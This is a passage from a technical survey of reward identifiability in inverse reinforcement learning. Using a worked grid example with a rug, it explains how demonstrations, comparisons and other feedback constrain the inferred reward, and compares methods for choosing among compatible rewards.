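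On a 20 by 20 grid with five actions, this means choosing 400 values and 1,600 margins. A perfect expert's policy determines none of these 2,000 numbers and establishes only that no margin is negative. Choosing the values amounts to potential shaping. The margins are a separate source of ambiguity, which is present in the rug example even with only two features. There, the margin of A over B is 2ρ − 2, and a perfect expert's complete policy still leaves a range of possible values for ρ.

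### An expert who errs at a known rate

Cao and colleagues study an expert who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of the policy, where λ is known. This is the maximum causal entropy model with β = 1/λ, so

λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of V over the next states).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (the average of V over the next states).

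The learner knows the policy, λ, γ and the transition probabilities, so V is the only unknown on the right. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state, and that each choice of V gives exactly one reward function, which produces the observed policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain unknown. On the 20 by 20 grid, the policy determines 1,600 numbers and leaves 400 unknown. The choice of those 400 is again potential shaping, so the margins are no longer ambiguous.

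An expert who errs therefore reveals more than a perfect one. At β = 1, the expert with ρ = 2.5 takes route A e³ (about 20) times as often as route B. A learner that knows this ratio can conclude that A is better by exactly 3. With the two features, 2ρ − 2 = 3, so ρ = 2.5.

This works only because mistakes become rarer as they lose more reward. An expert who picked a route at random one day in ten, regardless of how much reward that lost, would reveal no more than a perfect expert. The information also becomes harder to collect as β rises. At β = 5 the same expert crosses the rug about once in 3.3 million walks, so in practice the learner could not tell this expert from a perfect one.

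### The economists' version

Economists derived the same equations from different assumptions. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person makes a series of decisions and always picks the best option, but each option's value includes a random amount that only the person observes. For example, a phone call might make the short way across the rug worthwhile one morning. If these amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, an observer who sees only the choices will find that they follow the Boltzmann formula. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with matching units, this model and maximum entropy IRL predict the same behaviour from the same reward function. So even unlimited data can't show whether a walk across the rug was a mistake or a good decision made for private reasons.

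The economists Magnac and Thesmar had already shown in 2002 that such choices leave a potential for each state undetermined. Economists usually resolve this by fixing the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model. The learner compares how often the person picks each action with how often they pick the anchor, which gives the difference in Q between the two. Since the anchor's reward is known, the learner can then solve for V and then for every other reward.

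Kang calls this a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which behaviour the model can represent. If the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the inferred reward function still explains everything the person did, but it may give wrong predictions once the environment changes.

Some questions can be answered without an anchor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the logarithm of the expert's policy as a substitute reward function. This is the solution with V = 0 everywhere, and it describes an expert who considers only the next action. Summed along routes A, B and C at β = 1, the substitute gives −0.17, −3.17 and −2.17. The true totals are all 5.83 lower, so the substitute gives the exact differences between routes. If route A were blocked, the learner could correctly predict that the expert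 would choose C over B 73% of the time. The paper proves that the substitute gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, but only if the transitions and discount factor are unchanged.

The substitute reward also connects IRL precisely to behaviour cloning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to a standard form of IRL in which the candidate rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies. If nothing is going to change, an unrestricted reward function contains no more information than a cloned policy.

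### Adding a second discount factor or environment

An expert may choose an action for its immediate reward or for what it leads to, and a single policy doesn't separate the two. Observing a policy with a different discount factor can. Suppose the learner also watches a short-sighted walker who has the same values and the same β of 1, but cares only about the next step (γ = 0). Under the true reward, this walker prefers the first step of route A, at −1, to stepping onto the rug, at −3.5, by about 12 to 1. Under the shaped reward function in the table, stepping onto the rug would earn 6.5, and if the first cell on route A has a potential of 0, the walker would prefer the rug by about 1,800 to 1. The learner can't distinguish these reward functions by watching the original expert, but can by watching the short-sighted walker take one step.

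Cao and colleagues give the general condition, "value-distinguishing", under which two environments with different transitions, discount factors or both determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains in terms of shaping that the learner can't identify the reward if one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same nontrivial change to it. This can usually be ruled out, because only 2n potentials are available to satisfy nk equations. The constant can never be determined in a task that never ends.

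Observing the expert in a second environment can still fail to determine the reward. Suppose a walker moves forever on a floor coloured like a chessboard, always to a neighbouring cell, and the reward includes one bonus for each move that starts on black and a different one for each move that starts on white. Every walker alternates between the colours, so all policies collect the same bonuses from a given starting cell, whatever the discount factor. These bonuses therefore stay undetermined even if we observe the expert under two discount factors or on two such floors with different rugs. Letting the walker stand still in some cell would break the alternation.

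Environments that differ only slightly also cause a practical problem. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the two policies are nearly the same. The learner has to recover the rewards from the small differences between them, so minor errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions under which a reward learned from one expert transfers only to small changes in the transitions, while a reward learned from experts in two sufficiently different environments transfers to any change. The learner may also be able to choose the environments in which it observes the expert, as in the method of Villin and colleagues, whose guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of available environments grows.

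Observing a perfect expert in new environments can remove some of the ambiguity but not all of it. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call the removable part experimental and the rest representational. With state-only rewards, the representational ambiguity is limited to the scale of the reward and an added constant, which they regard as superficial.

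Observing an expert with a deadline can replace observing it in a second environment. With one move left, the expert considers only the immediate reward and any known reward for the final state. With two moves left, the next state also matters. If the reward function stays the same throughout, the changes in the expert's policy help separate immediate from later rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant if the expert could be in any state at some common time and different sequences of actions lead it to spend sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. When transitions are predictable, it is enough that the expert can stand still at the start, can reach every other state within d moves, and has at least d + 1 moves in total. A chessboard on which the expert cannot stand still fails the first condition, because after any given number of moves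 the expert can be on only one colour.

### What each kind of evidence leaves undetermined

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) set out these results systematically in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each kind of evidence, they ask which changes to the reward function would leave that evidence unchanged, assuming unlimited data from a single environment. Their reward functions can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, which adds another ambiguity, which they call S′-redistribution, when outcomes are random.

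Suppose the floor beside the rug is slippery, and a certain step lands on the rug half the time. The expert with ρ = 2.5 receives a penalty of 3.5 if the step lands on the rug and 1 if it misses, which averages 2.25. A reward function with no penalty for landing on the rug and a penalty of 4.5 for missing it has the same average. The expert can't choose where the step lands, so both reward functions produce the same behaviour.

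| Evidence | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Policy of a perfect expert | The value of each state and the margins of worse actions |
| Trajectories of a perfect expert | The same, and much of the reward in states the expert never visits |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational expert with known β | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Trajectories of that expert | The same, and rewards for moves that nobody can reach |
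| Exact total reward of every complete trajectory | Shaping with a start potential of zero, and unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, with known β | Shaping with the same potential at every start, and unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories, with known β | Only rewards for impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of trajectories | At least the scale, in some environments everything but the order and sign of the rewards, and impossible moves |

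Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the learner will do with the reward function. To plan the best behaviour in the same environment, the learner needs only a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Nearly every row of the table gives enough information for that, including the policy of a perfect expert.

Error-free comparisons of outcomes can fail to determine the best choice because they reveal only the order of the outcomes. In the earlier bet, the expert can take 1 for certain or toss a coin to win 4 or lose 4. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so the certain 1 is better. If winning were worth 10 instead, the order would be the same, but the gamble would be worth 3 on average and would be the better choice.

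Moving to a new environment is much harder. If the floor beside the rug dries out, the step never slips, and its true penalty falls to 1. The alternative reward function would give a penalty of 4.5 and might send the learner on a needless detour. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the evidence doesn't rule out S′-redistribution, a compatible reward function can give an action any average reward wherever the new transitions differ from the old. This worst case requires rewards that can vary with the next state. If they can't, S′-redistribution disappears, but the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues describe remains. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, likewise warn that a learner may recover a reward function that fits its data but fail at the intended task.

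The classification also assumes that the learner's model of the expert is exactly right. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational, so an extra number that a noisy expert seems to reveal is only as reliable as the learner's model of the noise.

### How quickly estimates improve

With limited data, the learner has to estimate even the parts of the reward that behaviour determines. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for linear rewards, the squared error in the weights also shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Up to logarithmic factors, no method can do better when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct. For the expert with ρ = 2.5 and β = 1, 400 walks would give a typical error in ρ of about 0.12, and halving it to 0.06 would take 1,600. The error measure in this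 guarantee counts errors that barely affect behaviour very little, and it doesn't count errors in the goal weight, which the three routes leave undetermined.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) consider the case where each state-action pair has its own reward. They first estimate the expert's policy, then use least squares to pick one reward function compatible with it. They prove bounds on how far this reward function is from the one they would get from the true policy. They state that the expert's true reward function may be a different one that is also compatible with the expert's policy.

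Other researchers estimate the whole feasible set. This requires a distance between sets, and in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward function in either set to the other set. They prove a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs, and show that sampling every state and action equally often comes within logarithmic factors of it. Sampling this way is practical for a small grid but not for a very large state space. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show that assuming rewards and transitions are linear in known features isn't enough to make estimating the feasible set efficient in a large state space.

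## Keeping every compatible reward versus choosing one

Many reward functions usually fit the evidence, whether the learner has seen a single walk or knows the expert's whole policy. The learner can keep all of them, perhaps with a probability for each, or choose one and plan with it. Ramachandran and Amir complained in 2007 that researchers treated IRL as a search for a single reward function, although a typical problem contains too little information to determine one. In their example, the expert's action in one state leads back to that state 40% of the time and to each of two others 30% of the time. A high reward in any of the three states would explain the action. They concluded that the learner needs a probability distribution over reward functions.

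*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) argues that estimating the set of compatible reward functions isn't enough in practice, because an engineer eventually has to choose one to use. Some members of the set, such as the all-zero reward function, are also useless because they don't distinguish the expert's behaviour from anyone else's.

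### Where the two approaches differ

| | Demonstrations as evidence | Classical IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Trajectories from some starting states | The expert's whole policy |
| Output | A region of reward functions, or a probability distribution over them | One reward function |
| Ambiguity | Uncertainty that remains after the evidence | A defect that a selection rule removes |

Some methods don't fit into one column. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which set the classical pattern, first describes all the reward functions that make a policy optimal, then gives three algorithms for choosing one. Two need the whole policy, and the third works from sampled trajectories. The feasible reward set of Metelli and colleagues mixes the columns the other way, since it starts from a whole policy and keeps every compatible reward function.

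Both approaches use the same inequalities, and a whole policy supplies more of them. Jeon and colleagues can therefore count IRL as one case of their formalism. The approaches differ only in what the learner does after writing the inequalities down. In the rug room, the inequalities imply that ρ is at least 1, and the learner needs a prior or a selection rule to get a more precise value.

### Choosing the largest margin

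Ng and Russell's rule is to choose a reward function that makes the expert's behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a linear program that finds the reward function with the largest total difference, summed over states, between the value of the expert's action and the value of the next-best action. The all-zero function has a total difference of zero, so it scores lower than any function that makes the expert's actions better than the rest. The rewards also need a size limit, because doubling them all would double the total difference.

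In the rug room, the only choice is among the three routes. Route A beats B by 2w_step − 2w_rug and beats C by −2w_step. If the weight vector has length 1, raising ρ increases the lead over B but reduces the lead over C. The smaller lead is largest when the two are equal, which happens when w_rug = 2w_step, so the rule gives ρ = 2.

Ng and Russell also prefer simple reward functions. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) explains that they subtract a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours small values. This penalty can set a weight that the demonstration leaves undetermined. Suppose the learner also has a weight for reaching the goal. All three routes reach it, so the goal weight has no effect on the margin, and the penalty sets it to zero. If the learner later has the option of staying at the start, it will stay there, because each step lowers its total reward and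 reaching the goal now earns nothing. Yet the demonstration gave no reason to think that the expert doesn't care about the goal.

Too large a penalty sets every weight to zero. If both rug-room weights must lie between −1 and 1, the rule gives ρ = 2 as long as the penalty is below two thirds per unit of weight. Above that, it sets both weights to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) analyses how to set the penalty to get the sparsest reward function (the one with the fewest nonzero rewards) without making every reward zero.

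In maximum margin planning, the designer supplies a loss function that measures how wrong each alternative is. The demonstration's required margin over an alternative grows with this loss, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) notes. The method looks for the smallest weights that meet this requirement for every alternative. It can also combine demonstrations from different environments if they share one reward function.

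For the rug room, ρ = 1 + L_B/L_C, where L_B and L_C are the losses the designer assigns to routes B and C. Equal losses give ρ = 2 again. If the designer assigns B three times the loss of C, ρ is 4, and if C has three times the loss of B, ρ is 1.33. By choosing the losses, the designer can get any value of ρ above 1 without changing the demonstration.

The linear programming paper from 2024 proposes another rule, which maximises the expert's lead over a policy known to be poor. In its experiments, a few trajectories from such a policy were enough to recover a useful reward function. In the rug example, the answer depends heavily on which poor policy is used. If the policy always takes route C, the largest lead comes from penalising steps as heavily as the region allows, so ρ = 1. If it always takes route B, the rule gives steps a weight of zero, so only the rug matters. Both answers lie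 on an edge of the region, where A ties with another route.

These rules can also allow for mistakes by the expert. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version in which the expert's action should beat each alternative by a margin of 1, with a penalty for any shortfall. One bad demonstration then increases the total penalty, but the program still has a solution.

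### Matching the expert without recovering the reward

Abbeel and Ng use the margin to make the choice of reward function much less important. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies and repeats two steps. It first finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert's feature counts score higher than those of every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list.

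Suppose the list starts with route B. The expert's counts are (0, 6) and B's are (2, 4), so the weights with the widest margin point in the direction (−1, 1). These weights penalise rug cells but reward steps, and the best route under them is C. With B and C both on the list, the weights with the widest margin point in the direction (−2, −1), or ρ = 2, and the best route is A. Once A is on the list, no weights can make the expert score higher than all three routes, so the algorithm stops.

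In general, the algorithm stops when the margin falls to some small number ε. For any true weights of length at most 1, at least one policy on the list then has an expected reward within ε of the expert's. A person can inspect the list and pick a policy. Alternatively, the learner can choose a policy at random at the start of each trajectory, with probabilities that bring its average feature counts within ε of the expert's. Its expected reward is then within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations needed grow only slightly faster than the number of features, and don't depend on the number of states.

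This is probably the best case for choosing one reward function at a time. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function. The weights only guide the search, so the first set did no harm by rewarding extra steps. But the guarantee applies only where the learner can match the expert's feature counts. If someone rearranges the furniture so that every route around the rug takes at least ten steps, no route has counts of (0, 6), and the learner then needs to know what the expert would trade off.

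### The most probable reward and the average reward

A learner with a probability distribution over reward functions can still reduce it to one. Ramachandran and Amir discuss three ways. The mean of the posterior minimises the expected squared error in the rewards, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. The third option is the most probable reward function. They state a theorem that Ng and Russell's classical method returns this reward function under a Laplacian prior, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero, if the expert's policy is optimal and the learner knows all of it.

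The connection between penalties and priors is clearest for Ng and Russell's sparsity penalty. To find the most probable reward function, the learner maximises the log likelihood plus the log prior. For a Laplacian prior, the log prior is a constant minus a multiple of the sum of the absolute rewards, and the subtracted term is Ng and Russell's penalty. Preferring sparse rewards therefore amounts to believing in advance that most states have little or no reward.

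Ramachandran and Amir omit the proof of this theorem. The margin fits the theory less exactly, because under the Boltzmann formula the log-probability of the expert's action levels off as its advantage in value over the alternatives grows, whereas Ng and Russell's total keeps rising in proportion. In the rug example, the two answers converge as the expert becomes more reliable. Among weights of length 1, those that make route A most probable give ρ = 2.45 at β = 1 and 2.09 at β = 5, and they approach the largest-margin answer of 2 as β rises further.

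Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), extend the idea to several other algorithms. They show that maximum margin planning without its loss function finds the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior, and that maximum entropy IRL does so under a uniform prior. Each result uses a likelihood specific to that algorithm. Almost any rule that maximises a score can be rewritten this way, so the equivalence doesn't justify the rule, but it helps show what the rule assumes.

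Choi and Kim prefer the most probable reward function to the posterior mean, because the mean can make the expert's own behaviour suboptimal. Their example is a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The best policy always tries to move right. The learner is given the optimal action in every state and the three middle rewards, and its prior is centred on the true values of the other two. Even so, the posterior mean makes the returning action optimal in the leftmost state, while the most probable reward function gives the correct policy.

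The region of compatible reward functions is convex, so an average of functions inside it is also inside it. The mean can fall outside the region only if the learner gives some probability to functions outside it, as the Boltzmann model does. In the rug room at β = 1, with a uniform prior over reward directions, the posterior mean gives ρ of about 6.6. Many reward directions under which the expert enjoys walking keep some probability, and they nearly cancel those under which the expert dislikes it. The average penalty for a step is therefore small, and the rug penalty is large by comparison.

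Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on simulated grids, using ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. With the correct Gaussian prior, using the most probable reward function lost less reward than using the mean in all four settings where they could compute both. The difference was large in one setting (0.16 against 2.21) and modest in the others (for example, 0.77 against 0.90). With a uniform prior, the mean did better in one of the four. Some of the difference may come from the sampling needed to estimate the mean.

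### Acting on the average reward

The mean has a stronger justification when the aim is to act well. For any fixed policy, the expected total reward is a linear function of the individual rewards, so averaging it over all possible reward functions gives the same result as calculating it once with the mean reward function. Ramachandran and Amir use this to prove that the best policy for the mean reward minimises expected regret. The learner can therefore keep the whole distribution and still plan with a single reward function.

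*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* extends the theorem to a new environment, which may have different transitions, a different discount factor, or a limit on some cost. The learner averages the reward functions that fit the expert's demonstrations in the old environment and uses the average to plan in the new one.

Consider a new room in which going round the rug takes 9 more steps than crossing it and avoids 4 rug cells. Going round is better if 4ρ is more than 9, so the deciding value is 2.25. The methods described so far disagree about what to do:

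| Method | ρ | Choice in the new room |
|---|---|---|
| Largest lead over route C | 1 | Cross |
| Maximum margin planning, C three times as wrong as B | 1.33 | Cross |
| Largest margin | 2 | Cross |
| Even average over the compatible region | 2.41 | Go round |
| Most probable weights of length 1, β = 1 | 2.45 | Go round |
| Maximum margin planning, B three times as wrong as C | 4 | Go round |
| Posterior mean, β = 1 | 6.6 | Go round |

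The even average points along the middle of the 45-degree wedge, which gives ρ of about 2.41 and favours going round. That is the right choice for the expert's true ρ of 2.5, where crossing would lose 1. It is partly luck, because the demonstration of route A also fits a ρ of 2.1, where going round would lose 0.6. If all directions in the wedge are equally likely, there is only a 53% probability that ρ exceeds 2.25 and going round is better. A learner that keeps the distribution can compute this probability and ask the expert when the decision is this close. The number 2.41 alone isn't enough to compute it.

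The theorem about the mean applies to expected regret from a given starting state, or averaged over starting states. Ramachandran and Amir state it for a wider family of measures that combine the losses in different states, but their argument doesn't support the wider claim, because some of these measures depend on whether large losses occur together. The theorem also assumes that the learner won't find out more about the reward before it acts, so it leaves out the benefit of asking a question first.

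The reward functions must also share a scale, which the demonstration doesn't supply. The even average over the wedge used weights of length 1. If the learner instead fixes the penalty for a step at 1 and averages ρ over the same directions, the average is infinite, because ρ grows without bound as the directions approach the rug axis. This learner would accept a detour of any length to avoid one rug cell. The average also depends on the units. If the learner measures the rug in square feet, with four to a cell, an even average over the compatible directions gives a ρ of about 5.1 per cell, while the largest-margin rule still gives 2.

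Averaging over the compatible rewards doesn't recover the goal weight either. If positive and negative values are equally likely beforehand, and every route reaches the goal, the mean goal weight is zero. With that weight, a learner that can stay at the start will do so, as it did with the sparsity penalty. The full distribution would at least show that the goal weight is unknown.

### Averaging when nothing else is known

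The paper on reward centroids shows that an even prior can favour some policies over others. In the rug room, if all directions are equally likely, route B has a 45% chance of being best, C 42.5% and A 12.5%. The learner therefore considers route A unlikely to be best before it has seen any evidence about the expert's tastes.

The paper instead uses a prior that makes every deterministic policy equally probable, and averages the compatible reward functions under this prior to get their centroid. If every action in every state has its own reward and the expert is perfect, the rescaled centroid gives 1 to the expert's action and 0 to every other action in the states the expert visits. In other states, the paper's algorithm gives every action the same reward. For a maximum causal entropy expert who reaches every state, the centroid is the logarithm of the expert's policy.

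Both formulas appeared earlier as rewards that reproduce the expert's behaviour without explaining it. In one of the paper's simulations, the expert moves right for a few steps on a 10 by 10 grid and then stops. The learner then acts in a new grid, where each arrow action moves it the opposite way. When it plans with the centroid, it tries to repeat the expert's actions in the states where the expert took them. Because no features connect one state to another, averaging the rewards results in something close to copying.

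The prior also depends on the environment, so a designer who believed it would have to change their beliefs about the expert's tastes whenever the environment changed. The paper acknowledges this and describes the prior as a mathematical tool rather than a belief about how the expert's reward arose. It also notes that the prior may not treat policies equally in a different environment.

### Preparing for the worst compatible reward

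A learner without a credible prior can instead choose the action, policy or estimate with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible region, as Lazzati and Metelli propose. They criticise the more common practice of picking any compatible reward function and treating it as the true one, partly because it gives no estimate of the possible loss.

In the new room, with weights of length 1, going round loses at most 3.54, when ρ is 1. Crossing can lose up to 4, when the expert cares only about the rug. A cautious learner therefore goes round. If the learner may choose at random, it can reduce its largest expected loss to 1.88 by going round 53% of the time. As with averaging, the choice depends on how the weights are scaled. If the learner fixes the step penalty at 1 and sets no upper limit on ρ, the possible loss from crossing is unlimited, so the learner always goes round.

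Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated person, Alice, who values passing certain objects on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of simulated feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, were compatible with differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so they didn't establish which policy she preferred. The method reports the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary compatible reward function could be wrong by up to 1.64.

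Keeping the whole region lets the designer see how large the error could be. If a possible error of 0.82 is too large for the task, the designer knows to collect more feedback. The same region may be small enough for one decision and much too large for another. When the task is to report a reward function, the most cautious choice may lie outside the feasible region, because it is chosen to be close to all the candidates and doesn't have to be one of them.

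The paper on reward centroids argues that worst-case planning can be too conservative and that finding the policy is generally computationally hard. Worst-case planning also takes full account of reward functions that hardly anyone would consider plausible. Yet some ordinary imitation methods already plan for the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli point out that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can be read as minimising the largest possible shortfall against the expert, over all reward functions that are linear in the features.

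### Grading reward functions instead of excluding them

Keeping every compatible reward function can also be impractical. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) shows that learning the feasible set may require a sample of the expert's behaviour from every state. The proof uses two actions and a single weight, the reward for taking the first action in any state. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, the weight can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the second action in just one state out of a million, the only compatible weight is 0. A learner that has seen only the first action can't determine which set is correct until it has sampled every state.

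The feasible set, which contains every reward function compatible with the expert's demonstration, has infinitely many members, so no program can list them. It also treats all excluded functions as equally wrong. Suppose an expert who could have a muffin, a cake or a soup chooses the muffin. One reward function gives these 0.99, 1 and 0, and another gives them 0, 1 and 0. The feasible set excludes both because both make the cake the best choice, even though the first describes someone who likes muffins almost as much as cake and the second describes someone who gets nothing from muffins.

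Lazzati and colleagues therefore measure how far each reward function is from fitting the expert's behavior by subtracting the expert's total reward under that function from the best total available. This difference is 0.01 for the first function, 1 for the second, and 0 for every function in the feasible set. In the rug room, with a step penalty of 1, the difference is 0.2 when ρ is 0.9 and 2 when ρ is 0.

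The CATY-IRL algorithm tests whether a given reward function is compatible with an expert's demonstrations. It first explores the environment thoroughly enough to plan well for any reward function. For each candidate, it then estimates the best achievable total reward, subtracts the average total in the demonstrations, and accepts the candidate if the difference is below a threshold. If the estimated difference is accurate to within ε, lowering the threshold by ε avoids accepting bad candidates, and raising it by ε avoids rejecting good ones. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of features and the length of the task, but not on the number of states.

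This makes it feasible to test reward functions in large environments, but someone still has to propose them and choose among those accepted. The measure also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing all the weights by ten reduces the miss at ρ = 0 from 2 to 0.2, and the all-zero function always scores a perfect 0. Limiting rewards to between −1 and 1, as Lazzati and colleagues do, rules out very large rewards but still allows rewards close to zero.

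The framework can also handle an expert whose loss of reward is known to fall within some range. Taking route A instead of B loses 2 − 2ρ, so if the expert's walk along A lost at most 2, any ρ of at least 0 is compatible. If the learner also knows that the walk lost at least 1, only values from 0 to 0.5 remain. The walk now sets a maximum for ρ, whereas it set only a minimum when the expert was perfect, and the all-zero function is no longer compatible.

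## Demonstrations compared with other feedback, and demonstrations from several environments

After watching the expert take route A, the learner knows only that ρ is at least 1. A second demonstration in the same room adds nothing, because a perfect expert takes route A again. To narrow the range, the learner has to ask the expert for another kind of feedback or watch the expert in a different environment.

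### What each query is worth

Larian and colleagues compared demonstrations with three other kinds of feedback. All four kinds give half-space constraints if the expert is perfect. If a step costs 1, the rug room gives these examples:

| Feedback | Example | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The expert takes route A | ρ ≥ 1 |
| Comparison | The expert looks at routes B and C and prefers C | ρ ≥ 2 |
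| Correction | A robot takes route B, and the expert redirects it along A | ρ ≥ 1 |
| Emergency stop | A robot sets out on route B, and the expert halts it at the rug | Stopping short of the goal is better than crossing |

To measure how much each kind of feedback reveals, they used one small gridworld with two features. They drew random queries of a single kind, with budgets of 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20, and calculated what share of the possible weights remained. They repeated this 100 times for each budget.

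Demonstrations left the smallest feasible region at every number of queries. A single demonstration reduced it to a narrow wedge, and further demonstrations changed it little. Comparisons left a wide wedge at first, which shrank steadily but came close to the size of the demonstrations' wedge only from about 15 queries. With corrections and emergency stops, the wedges soon stopped shrinking much and were still wide after 20 queries, with emergency stops leaving the widest.

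Demonstrations do well because each one gives many inequalities, whereas a comparison gives only one. Counting queries favours demonstrations, though, because it ignores that a person usually takes longer to carry out a whole task than to choose between two recordings of it. Emergency stops do badly because each one compares a trajectory with its own beginning, so it can only constrain features that occur on that trajectory.

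### Why unlimited comparisons reveal more

Larian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a smaller region than any of the other three kinds. For demonstrations, each inequality compares an optimal trajectory with an alternative that has the same starting state. The expert can compare any two trajectories, so a complete set of comparisons includes all of these inequalities and usually some others, which can't enlarge the region.

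The region is strictly smaller only if at least one comparison is new. The proof assumes that the demonstrations leave the order of some pair of trajectories undetermined, and that the reward functions that imply the wrong order for that pair make up a positive share of the region. This assumption fails if the room has only routes A and B, because a demonstration of A then gives the complete ranking. Some comparisons between rejected routes are also redundant, such as one between C and a ten-step version of C.

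The expert's preference for C over B does add information. C takes four more steps than B and avoids two rug cells, so the preference implies −8 ≥ −4 − 2ρ, or ρ ≥ 2. The demonstration couldn't establish this, because an expert with ρ = 1.5 would also take route A but would prefer B to C. If the learner doesn't know in advance that steps have negative reward, the comparison narrows the wedge from 45 degrees to about 27. This would matter if someone closed route A, because the learner would then have to choose between B and C.

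The rug room also shows why a few random comparisons can reveal less than one demonstration. One comparison leaves 180 degrees, two different comparisons picked at random leave 78 on average, and all three leave 27. The demonstration alone leaves 45 degrees but can't reduce that further.

The proof for emergency stops assumes that a halted walk is one of the trajectories the expert can compare. If the learner showed the expert only complete walks to the goal, an emergency stop could reveal something about the goal weight that no comparison would.

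Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, had already proved a weaker result for policies. A complete ranking of the policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing which one is best, though it may leave just as much. They also estimated how quickly random rankings narrow the region. Under their simplifying assumptions, each random half-space constraint removes half of the wrong reward functions that remain, so removing x% of them takes

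k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100)) constraints.

This comes to about 3.3 constraints for 90% and 10 for 99.9%.

The estimate is too optimistic once the region is small. Weights close to the true ones rank nearly every pair of trajectories correctly, so few comparisons can exclude them. With two weights, if the constraints are drawn uniformly from the half-planes that contain the true weights and have the origin on their boundary, the average share of directions left after k constraints is 1/(k + 1). Ten constraints then leave about 9%, not 0.1%. This slower decline is more consistent with the 15 or so comparisons it took to approach a demonstration in the gridworld.

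Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints on the true reward isn't feasible in practice. Their method produces rankings without asking anyone to rank trajectories. It clones the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and ranks less noisy trajectories above noisier ones. It assumes that more noise makes the behaviour worse.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

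A learner can also mix the two kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues suggest asking for whichever kind has the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the reward function. If the expert is perfect and there are no ties, the reward function determines the expert's answer, so the expected gain equals the learner's uncertainty about that answer.

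If every direction of the weights is equally likely at first, a demonstration in the rug room gives 1.42 bits of information, and a comparison between any two routes gives 1 bit. Once the expert has taken route A, another demonstration in the same room adds nothing, while a comparison of B with C adds 0.98 bits. The learner should therefore ask for a demonstration first and a comparison second.

Jeon and colleagues found the same order in a larger experiment. They used eight gridworlds of 25 by 25 cells, four for learning and four for testing. The reward depended on the amounts of red, green and blue in each cell. The learner could ask a simulated perfect expert either to demonstrate a route from a start to a goal, using one of ten start-goal pairs in each training grid, or to compare two trajectories. In each of ten rounds, the learner chose the query it expected to leave the smallest feasible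 region. Jeon and colleagues averaged the results over 50 true reward functions.

Demonstrations were the better choice in the early rounds, but their benefit soon levelled off, and comparisons became better for fine-tuning. The learner that could use both ended with a smaller region and less regret on the test grids than one that used only demonstrations, and it needed fewer rounds than one that used only comparisons. Two earlier research teams had chosen by hand to use demonstrations first and then comparisons, one for planning robot motion and the other for Atari games.

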